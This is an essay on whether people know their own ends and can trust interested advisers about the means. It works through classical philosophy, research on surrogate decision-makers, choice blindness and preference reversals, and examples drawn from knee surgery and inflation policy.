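# Knowing one's ends and trusting others for the means: expert advice, interested advisers and the design of institutions

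## What is the difference between knowing what you want and knowing how to get it?

According to an old idea in ethics and political theory, people are the best judges of what they want but need others to tell them how to get it. A patient knows what she wants to be able to do, and asks a doctor which treatment will make it possible. Voters know what kind of country they want to live in, and ask economists or engineers which policies would produce it. If that is right, the main risk is that advisers may gain by recommending something other than the best course, and institutions should guard against that.

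In March 1788, Alexander Hamilton came close to this idea in *The Federalist Papers*, the essays that urged Americans to ratify their Constitution. He granted that the people usually intend the public good, but said they do not always reason correctly about the means of promoting it. He added that "parasites and sycophants" surround them, along with men who enjoy more of their confidence than they deserve. The Journal of the American Revolution's *A Bolingbrokean Argument Hidden in Hamilton's Federalist 71* (2022) reprints the paragraph. Hamilton was writing about motives, and a person can mean well with only a hazy notion of what she is aiming at, so the modern claim that people know what they want is stronger than his.

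### Ends, means and the aims in between

An *end*, or fundamental value, is something that a person or a public wants for its own sake. A *means* is something they want only because it helps to bring about an end. Many goals, called *intermediate aims*, fall between the two. Low inflation, for example, is a means to further ends, such as savings that keep their value, but politicians and voters often treat it as an end. A rough test of whether something is an end is whether anyone would still want it if it led to nothing else. A knee operation fails this test, so it is a means.

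Take a patient with a damaged knee who wants to keep hiking. Her surgeon earns a fee for each operation and nothing for sending her to a physiotherapist. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, offers a compact way to write down what each of them knows. The value of an option $a$ is

$$V(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of each outcome if she takes option $a$, and $u(o)$ is how much she values that outcome. She supplies $u$. For $P$ she needs somebody else. Some made-up chances show how the two fit together:

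| | Hikes again | Walks but cannot hike | Lasting pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Operation | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| Operation, as the surgeon describes it | 65% | 30% | 5% |

Suppose she rates hiking again at 100, walking without hiking at 60 and lasting pain at 0. The exercises then have an expected value of 77 and the operation 74, so she should do the exercises. If the surgeon understates the risk of lasting pain, as in the bottom row, the operation appears to be worth 83 and she chooses it. The surgeon has still told her the truth about her chance of hiking again and has not changed what she wants. A patient who rates walking without hiking at only 20 would do better with the operation even on the true figures (68 against 59). The surgeon therefore cannot work out which treatment is right from the medical facts alone.

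A country may want less unemployment without higher inflation. It could cut interest rates, subsidise hiring, retrain people or lower payroll taxes, but few voters can say what any of these would do. One group offering an opinion is an employers' federation whose members would save money if the payroll tax fell. So far this resembles the knee example, but both goals here are intermediate aims, since people want an income, a place in the world and money that holds its value. The country also has no single $u$, because a retired saver and an unemployed builder will weigh a point of inflation against a point of unemployment very differently. "What the country wants" is therefore shorthand for the result of some procedure that combines its people's preferences.

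Aristotle drew this distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he wrote that people deliberate about means and never about ends. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. He assumes that end, asks what would achieve it most easily and best, and works backwards until he reaches something he can do himself. If a necessary step is impossible, he gives up the search. The hiker might work back from climbing the mountain to strengthening a knee, then to a course of exercises, and then to a phone call on Monday morning.

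Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle literally meant that we deliberate about means and not ends. *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends* (Cammack, 2013) describes the usual reading, on which the Greek phrase behind "means" covers everything that pertains to an end, including the decision about what would count as reaching it. David Wiggins gives the example of someone who wants an amusing evening. Most of her work lies in deciding what an amusing evening would be, and she can't look for means to it until she has decided. Cammack thinks Aristotle meant exactly what he wrote. Deliberation in his sense concerns only what the person deliberating can bring about, and nobody can change the fact that flourishing is the point of a human life or healing the point of medicine. A trip to the pub, a game of pool and a night of television are then three means to an amusing evening. On her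 account, people can still reason about ends, but they are then practising philosophy rather than deliberating.

On Wiggins's reading, the hiker still has to decide whether long flat walks with the same friends would count as the hiking she cares about, and no surgeon can settle that for her. On Cammack's reading, hiking is itself a means to living well, and somebody else might know of a better one. Neither reading of Aristotle gives much support to the view that each person is the best judge of her own ends. Cammack's Aristotle allows that people can be wrong about their ends, as someone who chases wealth without limit is, and he leaves it to the political philosopher to establish the human end. Other critics doubt that anyone can settle her ends before she learns what the means would require her to give up, which would make ends and means even harder to separate.

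### The four premises

The old idea runs together several claims that could be true or false separately:

1. People judge their own ends reliably.
2. They cannot find the best means alone.
3. Some other people can.
4. Those other people may gain by misstating the best means.

The conclusion is that institutions should leave ends to the people concerned and secure trustworthy advice about means.

"Reliably" can mean that a person is usually right (absolute reliability) or that she is right more often than anyone else who might decide for her (comparative reliability). The hiker may be poor at predicting how much she would miss the mountains and still predict it better than a surgeon who has met her twice. Comparative reliability is enough to give a person the last word about her ends, but her absolute reliability affects how much help she should get before deciding. If people are often wrong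 about what they want, and everyone else is wrong about it more often, it makes sense to let them decide but also give them time, trial periods and a chance to reverse the decision.

Early arguments for trusting the layperson mostly concern the ability to judge a product, which is slightly different from knowing one's ends. In Aristotle's *Politics* (Benjamin Jowett's translation, 1999), an objector argues that only physicians can call a physician to account and only geometers can choose a geometer, so ordinary citizens should neither elect officials nor examine their conduct. Aristotle replies that the people as a body may judge as well as the experts or better, and that in some arts the maker is not the best judge of the product. The master of a house judges it better than its builder does, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.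 *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many* (Hatzistavrou, 2021) separates this part of the chapter from its more famous opening about the collective wisdom of the multitude. This part concerns which matters ordinary citizens should control, and in it Aristotle defends the constitution of the Athenian lawgiver Solon, under which they elected and inspected officials who came mainly from the wealthy.

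Aristotle's householder knows whether a means has worked. He can tell that the roof leaks without knowing how to build one or having thought hard about what he wants from a home. Plato had already made a similar point in the *Republic*, where the flute-player knows from experience which flutes play well and instructs the maker, who obeys. But the flute-player is a skilled user, unlike a patient facing her first knee operation. Paul Shorey, who translated the passage, also notes that the poet Coleridge disagreed, because he thought that a groom knows more about horses than his master.

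The American philosopher John Dewey gave the idea its most familiar form in the 1920s, in an argument against government by experts. He wrote that the wearer of a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. The layperson's claim to know best is strongest here, because the evidence is a feeling that only the wearer has. But the example shows less than people sometimes suppose, since a person can know where a shoe hurts without knowing what they want most, let alone how to trade one want against another.

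The premise that people cannot find the best means alone is a claim about *epistemic dependence*, which is relying on what others know because one cannot check it oneself. The premise is true only if a person's own reading and experiments would leave her with a worse answer than good advice would. They often do, and she cannot always tell afterwards whether she chose well. If the hiker's knee improves after the operation, she cannot tell whether the exercises would have worked as well. Nor can a country repeat a year without the interest-rate cut to compare the results. Even experts sometimes depend on others. Aristotle notes that physicians who fall ill call in other physicians, because their feelings might distort their judgement of their own case.

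The premise that some other people can find the best means requires more than comparative reliability, since a pilot who is less lost than the passengers can still run the ship aground. Plato's best-known image for this comes from an earlier book of *The Republic*. The captain of a ship is bigger and stronger than his crew but a little deaf, short-sighted and not much of a navigator. The sailors quarrel over the helm, though none has learned to steer, and they threaten to cut to pieces anyone who says that steering can be taught. They drug the captain, take over the ship and call whoever helped them a fine seaman. They dismiss the one man who studies the seasons, the stars and the winds as a star-gazer.

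Plato meant the image as part of his case for the rule of philosophers. It assumes that a true pilot is aboard and that nobody disputes where the ship should go. The first assumption is fairly safe when a surgeon treats a common injury, but much less safe when a government wants to know how a payroll tax cut will affect employment in three years. If no one can predict this, protecting the advice from corruption will not help much, and the country would do better to try policies on a small scale and watch what happens. Even if a true pilot is aboard, the captain still has to pick him out from among the men shouting for the helm.

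An *interested adviser* is one who gains or loses by what the advised person decides. Such a stake does harm only if the option that benefits the adviser differs from the one that best serves the person advised, and that person cannot notice the misstatement in time. A surgeon paid according to how many patients hiked again would also have a stake, but the hiker would have little to fear from it. Even an adviser who may gain by misleading someone will not necessarily do so. The possibility justifies some suspicion, but how much an institution should spend on safeguards depends on how often advisers mislead people and how much damage this does.

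The supporters of the rule of law, whose case Aristotle sets out in a later chapter of the *Politics*, saw that an adviser's incentives matter as much as his skill. They conceded that a sick man does better with a physician than with a medical book, but said he would prefer the book if he suspected that his enemies had bribed the physician to kill him. They saw no such danger in the ordinary case, because the physician cures his patient and takes his fee. But the surgeon's fee depends on which treatment the hiker chooses.

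An adviser can also mislead by pleasing. In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), Socrates imagines a cook and a doctor competing before boys, or men as foolish as boys, over which of them understands good and bad food, and says the doctor would starve to death. Near the end of the dialogue, he expects an Athenian court to treat him as a jury of children would treat a doctor prosecuted by a cook. The cook accurately complains that the doctor cuts and burns the children, gives them bitter drinks and makes them go hungry, while the cook gave them all sorts of nice things. The doctor's only honest answer is that he did it for their health, and the children would howl at him.

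The trial is a real problem for Dewey's shoe example. The wearer's pain is good evidence that the shoe is bad. The children's pain is equally real, and they report it correctly, but it isn't evidence of whether the treatment is working. How far people can judge their advisers by results therefore depends on whether the results they can feel match the results they care about. In housing and footwear they mostly do. In medicine and economic policy they often differ for months or years, which is long enough for people to choose an adviser who pleases them, like the cook, over one who can help them.

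Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives three sources of bad advice. The speaker may lack good sense and so hold a false opinion. He may hold a true opinion but keep it to himself because he is a bad man. Or he may be sensible and upright but lack goodwill towards his hearers, and so fail to recommend what he knows to be best. A *trustworthy adviser*, then, is competent, honest, and guided by the ends of the person advised. The last condition is easy to overlook. A surgeon who sincerely thinks that a perfect scan matters more than a summer on the hills can be skilled and truthful and still advise a hiker badly. Aristotle was teaching speakers how to win confidence, and he observes that an audience will trust anyone it *thinks* has all three qualities. A speaker therefore benefits from appearing to have them, whether or not he does.

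Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs a further premise. One option is an appeal to competence, which says that whoever judges a matter best should decide it. Since people judge their own ends best, they should decide them. But if a friend, a psychologist or a computer program turned out to know the hiker's ends better than she does, this argument would no longer support leaving the decision to her. The other option is an appeal to rights. The hiker may choose what to do with her own knee and her own life, even if she chooses badly. On that view, institutions should leave ends to the people concerned even if the premise about ends is false, though people would need trustworthy advice about means just as much.

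## How well do people know their own ends?

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the best-known case for trusting people about their own lives in *On Liberty* (1859), where he gave two reasons. A person cares more about how her life goes than anyone else does, except a few people who are strongly attached to her. And the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else could. Society has to rely on general presumptions about what is good for people, and will often apply even a correct one to the wrong person. Mill thought that others could offer her advice, and even press it on her, but that she should be "the final judge".

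Neither reason quite shows that people know their ends. Caring about a result gives someone a motive to think hard, but a gambler who badly needs to win knows no more about the next card than anyone else at the table. People's knowledge of their own feelings comes closer to showing it. The hiker with the damaged knee knows better than her surgeon how much it hurts to come downstairs, and how she felt last summer when her friends went to the mountains without her, but she still has to work out her priorities from this evidence.

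In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues that considerations like these create only a fairly weak presumption against interfering with people for their own good. He quotes the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, who complained that nobody had proved most adults know their interests so well that compulsion could never help them. Dworkin thinks Mill's flat ban on such compulsion depends on a separate argument, that choosing for oneself is valuable even when one chooses badly.

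Mill made large concessions in his economic writing. He nearly reversed the old idea, since he thought people usually know the means used in their own trade better than a government would, but doubted that buyers always know what is worth having. They can judge food and furniture, but the people who most need education often want it least. (In *The Principles of Political Economy*, the economist Henry Sidgwick later doubted whether consumers would keep judging even ordinary goods better than governments as those goods grew more complicated, but that is a worry about means.) Mill also made exceptions for children, for people who had lost their reason, and for anyone trying to decide irrevocably what would be best for them in the distant future, with marriage as his most important example. He trusted people's judgement of their own interests when it came from experience, especially present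 experience, and someone making a lifelong commitment hasn't had that experience yet.

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, turned Mill's idea into a rule about the burden of proof. Under his *presumption of personal autonomy*, everyone counts as the best judge of his or her own good unless somebody makes a compelling case to the contrary. People can often be wrong about their own good and still judge it better than others would, so their mistakes alone don't defeat the presumption. Dahl used it to argue against guardianship, which is government by a supposedly better-qualified minority. Researchers can test the comparison on a much smaller scale by asking people to say what someone else wants.

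### How well others guess

Doctors often have to treat patients who can no longer say what they want, and in most American states they must then ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. To test how well this works, researchers ask patients about imaginary cases and separately ask a relative to predict their answers. In one case, the patient has had a major stroke, has been in a coma for months and will probably not wake up, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers. The relatives were right about 68% of the time. Those the patient had picked did no better than the next of kin the law would have assigned, and talking about treatment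 beforehand did not help. In several studies, doctors did worse than the relatives.

Even 68% may flatter them, because some answers are easy to guess. In one scenario in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, relatives predicted with 96% accuracy whether 200 people would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 195 of the 200 wanted it, so a stranger who guessed "yes" every time would have beaten the relatives. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

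$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs that agree and $p_e$ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often each side says "yes". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. With $p_o = 0.96$ and $p_e \approx 0.951$, the relatives' kappa was only 0.18, their best result in four scenarios.

Newer surveys have asked about broader priorities as well as treatments. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over who had each rated, on a four-point scale, how much 11 aspects of dying mattered to their partner. On average, they matched their partner's own rating on 5.1 of the 11. They did better at telling what was important from what wasn't (8.6 out of 11), although some items were easy, since almost everyone wants to be able to communicate. 42% were wrong about whether choosing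 where to die was important to their partner. More than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. The most confident scored about two-thirds of an item higher than the least confident.

Hara, Ajitomi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, compared 218 patients at one hospital with 324 relatives and friends whom the patients had named to speak for them. Independence in daily life mattered to 88% of the patients, but only 65% of the relatives and friends predicted that it would. Long life mattered to 37% of the patients, but 52% of the relatives and friends predicted that it would. Asked what they themselves wanted for the patient, 55% of the relatives and friends wanted treatment to continue until they were satisfied, compared with 30% of the patients. They may have attributed their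 own hopes to the patients, though a survey like this can't establish that.

Doctors can misjudge what patients want by even more. According to Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, doctors thought 71% of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also thought 96% of those considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but 59% did. Mulley earns royalties from tools that help patients work out what they want. The paper does not give the size of the survey, though the first gap is so wide that sampling error is unlikely to explain it. In *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, a more recent study of advanced pancreatic cancer, doctors mostly shared the preference of patients who went on to want chemotherapy, but they agreed much less often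 with patients who wanted only relief of symptoms.

In all these studies, the researchers treat the patient's own answer as the truth. If a woman ticks "do not revive" on a bad morning and her husband says that she would want to live, they mark the husband wrong. They have therefore shown that the people most likely to overrule a patient would often be mistaken about what she says she wants. This is good support for Dahl's presumption, but much weaker support for the claim that people usually know their own ends.

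Relatives and doctors are no longer alone in predicting what patients want. Shalowitz and his colleagues tested a crude rule, which predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. The rule used no information about the individual patient, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, against 78.4% for relatives in the same scenarios. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) want to build an AI version that learns from a patient's own writings and records. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, they report that other researchers' prototype reached 70.6% accuracy, about as good as a relative. Another AI model, based on interviews, predicted people's answers about their attitudes and values almost as consistently as those people repeated them two weeks later. Such programs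 may well come to replace a husband's guess about a wife in a coma. A patient who can still speak is in a different position, because what she says is what the programs are trained to predict.

Her answers may change. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that followed 5,711 patients. In 10 of them, more than half the patients changed their minds at least once. Broad goals, such as living longer or avoiding pain, were no steadier than preferences about particular treatments. The method exaggerates the instability somewhat, because a single change of answer was enough to count, and patients who were asked more often had more chances to change. Even so, the review is evidence against the idea that people's ends stay fixed while their opinions about means change.

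Some of these changes concern means rather than ends. If a patient stops wanting to live as long as possible after learning that chemotherapy will not give her much more time, she may have kept all her values and only corrected a belief about the treatment. Changes that follow a spell of depression are harder to classify. Stability also depends on the goal. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers asked frail older people to rate six aims up to three times over 24 weeks. Only 61% gave steady answers about the importance of extending life, but at least 80% did about each of the other aims, which included comfort, independence and supporting the people close to them. A person may be sure that she wants these things but much less sure how many more years she wants.

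### Being wrong about what will satisfy

Psychologists can test people's self-knowledge more directly by asking them how they will feel after an event and then checking. Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson call such predictions *affective forecasting*. In a study published in 1998, they and their colleagues asked young university teachers how happy they would be in the years after winning or losing a permanent post. The teachers expected a large and lasting difference. But among people who had already been through the decision, those who had lost were about as happy over the first few years as those who had won. Gilbert and Wilson argue that people make this mistake because they overlook how well they will adapt and how much else will be going on in their lives.

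Linda Levine and her colleagues later argued that part of this effect comes from the way psychologists ask the questions. They ask people to predict how they will feel *about* an event, such as losing an election, but later ask how they feel in general, so the two answers naturally differ. Gilbert and Wilson replied that the error persists when the questions match. The size of the effect is less certain than popular accounts suggest, although few people on either side think such forecasts are generally accurate.

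If the teachers wanted happiness, they knew their end but made a mistake about means, because they misjudged how happy a permanent post would make them. If they wanted the post for its own sake, because they loved the work or thought they had earned it, the study found no mistake about their end. Researchers in this field tend to assume that people want happiness, which is one of the things in dispute.

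The mistake still complicates the division of labour between the hiker and her surgeon. In the made-up figures for her knee, the best treatment depended on how highly she rated walking without hiking. That rating reflects both her values and her prediction of how she will feel in two years. People who have already given up hiking may know more than she does about how that feels.

Gilbert and his colleagues found something similar in 2009, when they asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute date. The women predicted better when they knew only how much one previous woman had enjoyed meeting the same man than when they had his photograph and profile, though most of them thought the profile would be more useful. So another person's experience can improve a forecast that seems entirely private, although the hiker should look for someone who misses the mountains for the same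 reasons she does.

In another experiment, Gilbert and Jane Ebert let photography students keep one of two prints they had made. Some students could swap it during the next few days, and the others had to decide at once. Those who could swap liked their print less. But when the researchers let students choose between the two arrangements, most preferred the one that let them change their minds. Being able to reverse a decision may therefore make people less content with what they choose, though it is probably still a useful safeguard for someone who is unsure about having a serious operation.

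In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) draws a much more radical conclusion from research on irrational choice. She would ban cigarettes, make people save more and limit how much they can borrow. Her leading example is a man about to swallow antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. Anyone would stop him, and Conly thinks smokers are in much the same position, since most of them wish they had never started. She thinks people have reasonable goals but keep choosing things that defeat them, and she does not claim to know their ends better than they do.

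The antifreeze case is easy because the man would put the glass down if he knew what was in it. A smoker may know the risk and smoke anyway. Conly would say that he only "sort of" knows it, because he doesn't imagine the illness vividly enough. She admits that nobody can draw a sharp line between people who appreciate a danger and people who don't. But the lack of a line is also a problem for her view, because a legislator who cares more about long life than the smoker does can always describe their disagreement as the smoker's error about means.

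### Preferences that depend on the question

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments that cast doubt on whether people even have settled preferences to forecast. One bet gave a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1. Another gave a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2. On average the two pay almost the same (\$3.95 and \$3.94). Many people chose the safer bet but asked a higher price for the riskier one when they had to sell them. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 people asked more for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, designed experiments to discredit the finding, but the pattern persisted.

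The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, instead of recalling one they already have.

The people in these experiments knew they wanted money, but the rate at which they would trade a likely small prize for an unlikely large one changed with how they were asked. An adviser needs to learn these rates from the person advised. With the figures for the knee, the best treatment changes when the value of "walks but cannot hike" crosses 50. If the hiker gives it 60 when the surgeon asks her to rate each outcome, and 40 when he asks what risk she would run to avoid it, the best treatment depends on which answer he uses. If all her answers fall between 70 and 90, the best treatment stays the same. Lichtenstein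 and Slovic used bets that were almost equal in value, where people have little reason for a firm preference, so their results are better evidence about close decisions than about decisions where one option is much better.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues in Sweden went further by secretly switching people's choices. In 2005, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In a few rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained why they preferred the face they had just turned down, and some mentioned features that only that face had. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*. In a later experiment, the team secretly reversed some of people's answers to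 a survey on moral questions, and 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view.

The photographs may show only that people don't keep track of choices they don't care about, since it matters little which of two strangers looks nicer. The moral survey is harder to dismiss. In both experiments, though, people had a preference when they gave it, but their memory of it and their account of the reasons were unreliable. An interested adviser could take advantage of that. If a surgeon wrongly "reminds" the hiker that she cared most about getting back to the mountains, she might agree and tell him why. He would then have misstated her ends as well as the means.

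### Ends that adapt and ends that change

A person can also be consistent about what she wants, yet want it only because she has never had a chance of anything better. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster called such wants *adaptive preferences* and modelled them on the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes, concludes that they are sour and no longer wants them. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to live within one's limits, which can be wise. The fox's preference shifts without his noticing, to spare him frustration.

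Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, applied the idea to poverty. She describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they did not protest or think their situation was wrong. Nussbaum concludes that governments should not treat people's existing preferences as decisive, and proposes a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, with bodily health near the top.

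Taken literally, the fox makes a mistake about means, because he still likes sweet grapes but wrongly believes that these ones are sour. Some of the women may have accepted their conditions because of a similar mistake. Someone who has never been well fed may not realise that her tiredness comes from hunger, and someone who has never seen a working tap in a village like hers will not campaign for one. Another philosopher, Serene Khader, adds that women who seem to accept deprivation are often striking a bargain. A wife who eats last may have sound ends and want to be healthy as much as anyone does, but have such bad options that she judges keeping the peace with her husband's family to be the best protection she can get.

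The woman who eats last because she believes she deserves less than her brothers may be mistaken about the end itself, and no fact about food or water would correct that. Her case seems to be the clearest exception to the first premise. Even so, it does not follow that an official should decide for her. Schooling, an income of her own and the company of women who live differently would give her the chance to think again. If she still held the same view afterwards, it would be harder to blame it on a lack of alternatives.

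L. A. Paul, an American philosopher, argues in her work on *transformative experience* that someone who has never had a child cannot know what having one will be like for her. Mill had a similar doubt about lifelong contracts, which he thought people lacked the experience to judge. Paul adds that having a child may also change what someone cares about most, so that the person who lives with the decision has different ends from the person who made it.

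Other parents can help with part of this by reporting how they sleep, what they gave up and whether they would do it again. A couple who ignore these reports are making an avoidable mistake about means. Paul replies that such reports describe parents in general, and a woman who has never wanted children may reasonably want to know what it would be like for *her*. Nor can a survey settle whether the values she has now should count, or those she would have later. Paul suggests that people might choose to have a child to discover what their life would become, or decline that discovery. Either way, the woman is not mistaken about her own ends, because some of them do not exist yet, and it is hard to see who else could tell her what they will be.

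### Do voters know what they want for their country?

Most of the evidence so far concerns people's decisions about their own lives, and Mill's claim about how well people judge covers only those decisions. But in an election, each voter helps to decide what happens to everybody else. A retired saver knows what inflation has done to his savings, but he can't tell from his own feelings how much unemployment other people should put up with to bring inflation down.

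Evidence also suggests that many voters take their views from politicians. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz used surveys that questioned the same people several times. During the 2000 American presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions, which pay for public pensions, in the stock market. As the proposal became better known, voters who learned where the candidates stood tended to adopt the view of the candidate they already preferred. Few switched candidates to match their own view of the proposal. Lenz found the same pattern on other issues and in other countries.

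How bad this is depends on what the voters borrowed. Investing pension contributions is a means to a secure old age, and the old idea recommends relying on others for means. A voter who trusts a party on pensions because it has served her ends before may be acting sensibly, if the party deserves that trust. But Paul Goren, another political scientist, found that voters borrow principles too. In American surveys from the 1990s, party loyalty influenced people's later support for equal opportunity, limited government and moral tolerance, while those principles did not influence their loyalty. Moral tolerance looks much more like an end than limited government does, which might be an intermediate aim.

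Hall, Johansson and their colleagues also tried their trick on Swedish voters before the 2010 general election. They altered people's answers on issues that divided the left from the right, so that the total put them on the opposite side. The voters noticed at most 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of the voters accepted the false total as their own position. Most of these issues were policies, like Lenz's examples, but it is still disconcerting that people could so readily defend policies they had not chosen.

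The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks that such failings undermine any plan to let citizens choose values while experts choose policies. In *Values-Only Voting?*, he directs this objection at Thomas Christiano, who has proposed such a plan. Brennan argues that cognitive bias, partisan loyalty and the lack of any incentive to think carefully damage voters' judgement of values as much as their judgement of facts. A single vote almost never decides a national election, so a voter loses nothing by holding a value that he has never examined. Brennan adds that many of the students he and Christiano have taught could not grasp the basic questions of political philosophy even when their grades depended on it.

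The students are the weakest part of his case. A course in political philosophy tests whether someone can state a theory and follow an argument about it. A student may fail the course and still know that she would accept higher taxes so that her grandmother could be looked after at home. Likewise, if the hiker failed the course, the surgeon would learn nothing from that about whether she wants to hike.

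The point about incentives is stronger, but it applies unevenly. An unemployed builder knows what unemployment is like without doing any research, but he would need months of study to judge whether a payroll tax cut would create jobs. Weak incentives therefore harm his knowledge of the facts more than his knowledge of his own interests. But he also has little incentive to ask whether he is being fair to the saver, to foreigners or to people not yet born. On those questions bias does him no harm, and it may even be pleasant if it lets him agree with his friends. Brennan is probably right about that part of political values.

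Brennan still has to identify someone who would judge better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a standard argument that democratic decisions tend to draw on better information about citizens' interests because more of the people affected take part. An economist may be less biased than the builder about what causes unemployment, but he has to learn from builders how it affects them, and the research on relatives and doctors gives little reason to think he would guess correctly. He also has interests of his own, including his savings, his job and his political party. If he and the builder disagree about how much inflation a country should accept to create another hundred thousand jobs, he can use his training to explain what the choice involves, but the builder is as entitled as he is to judge how much each group's losses should count.

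## Can people choose ends without knowing the means?

The builder and the economist can divide the work this way only if the builder can judge how much each loss should count without knowing much economics. Many philosophers doubt that anyone can. Real choices are between different amounts of several good things, people revise their ends once they learn what the means involve, and experts may be unable to report the facts without making value judgements of their own.

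### Unemployment against inflation

A voter who tells the government that she wants low unemployment and low inflation has told it very little, because almost everyone wants both. Suppose the central bank has three options (the figures are made up):

| | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Leave interest rates alone | 5% | 4% |
| Raise them a little | 3% | 5% |
| Raise them a lot | 2% | 7% |

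Let $k$ be the extra unemployment, in percentage points, that a voter would accept to bring inflation down by one point. She should then prefer the option with the lowest value of

$$L = \text{unemployment} + k \times \text{inflation}$$

The small rise beats leaving rates alone if $k$ is above 0.5, and the large rise beats the small one if $k$ is above 2. So an unemployed builder whose $k$ is 0.4 would leave rates alone, while a retired saver whose $k$ is 3 would choose the large rise. Neither needs to know how interest rates work to have a $k$, and the central bank can't work out their $k$ from a model of the economy. The bank only needs to know whether each person's $k$ is below 0.5, between 0.5 and 2, or above 2.

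Economists have estimated $k$ without asking people to state it. In 2001, Rafael Di Tella, Robert MacCulloch and Andrew Oswald used surveys of life satisfaction in 12 European countries and found that an extra point of unemployment lowered satisfaction about as much as an extra 1.7 points of inflation. That makes the average $k$ about 0.6, which would narrowly favour the small rise.

So people can weigh a trade-off without knowing which policies are available. (Thomas Christiano, whose plan Brennan attacked, includes trade-offs among the aims that citizens should choose.) But $k$ depends on facts as well as values. If the saver learns that his pension rises with prices, his $k$ might fall from 3 to 1, although he still wants what he wanted before. The builder's $k$ depends on how long he expects people to stay out of work. Inflation and unemployment are intermediate aims, so how much they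 matter to someone depends partly on how they affect people's lives, and an economist may know more about those effects than that person does.

There are also too many trade-offs for anyone to settle in advance. A voter with 12 aims would have to decide, for each of 66 pairs, how much of one aim she would give up for another. Her answers would also change with the amounts, since cutting inflation from 10% to 9% may matter more to her than cutting it from 3% to 2%. She could choose among the three options much more easily, but someone would have to work them out first.

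### Ends that change once people learn the means

Dewey, who had said that the wearer knows where the shoe pinches, did not think people could settle their ends before considering the means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he recalled Charles Lamb's comic tale of people who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. They like the taste so much that they keep building houses, shutting pigs inside and burning the houses down. Dewey remarked that this would not be absurd if an end had its value regardless of the means. He saw ends and means as a continuum, because whatever people achieve has further effects, and they have to live with whatever they do to achieve it. He therefore saw an aim as a provisional plan, which people should revise as they learn what carrying it out involves.

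The pork story doesn't quite refute the old idea that people can choose ends without knowing the means. The villagers also wanted somewhere to live, but they forgot to take that into account. A sensible adviser would have described the outcome as "pork and no house", and the villagers could have judged that for themselves.

Much of the revision that Dewey had in mind is of this kind. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of policy paths*, built on his work to propose a better way of advising governments about climate change. They reject what the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas called the *decisionist* model, in which politicians choose the objectives, researchers find the means without making value judgements, and politicians turn those means into law. One of their examples is the goal of keeping global warming below 2°C, which might require a great deal of bioenergy. *A policy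 advice model for the IPCC assessments*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, lists the possible harms: more deforestation, which might even increase emissions, higher food prices and a loss of biodiversity. Society would then have to ask how much harm it would accept to reach the goal. But 2°C is an intermediate aim, so people who settled for 2.3°C because they cared about hunger would not have changed their ends.

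Sometimes the end changes. The hiker might start swimming to strengthen her knee, discover that she loves it and stop caring about the mountains. Nobody could have told her this beforehand by listing side effects. This possibility is a good reason to let her try the exercises before an operation she can't reverse, and to ask her again in three months what she wants, but it doesn't justify letting the physiotherapist decide for her.

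Henry Richardson, an American philosopher, described another way that learning about means affects ends. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), he argued that people often have to *specify* an end before they can pursue it. They replace a vague end with a narrower one by saying what, when, where, how or with whom, so that achieving the narrower end generally counts as achieving the original. The hiker might turn "keep hiking" into "climb one mountain each summer with my friends". The climb is itself hiking, rather than a means to it. What the surgeon tells her about her knee may affect which version she chooses.

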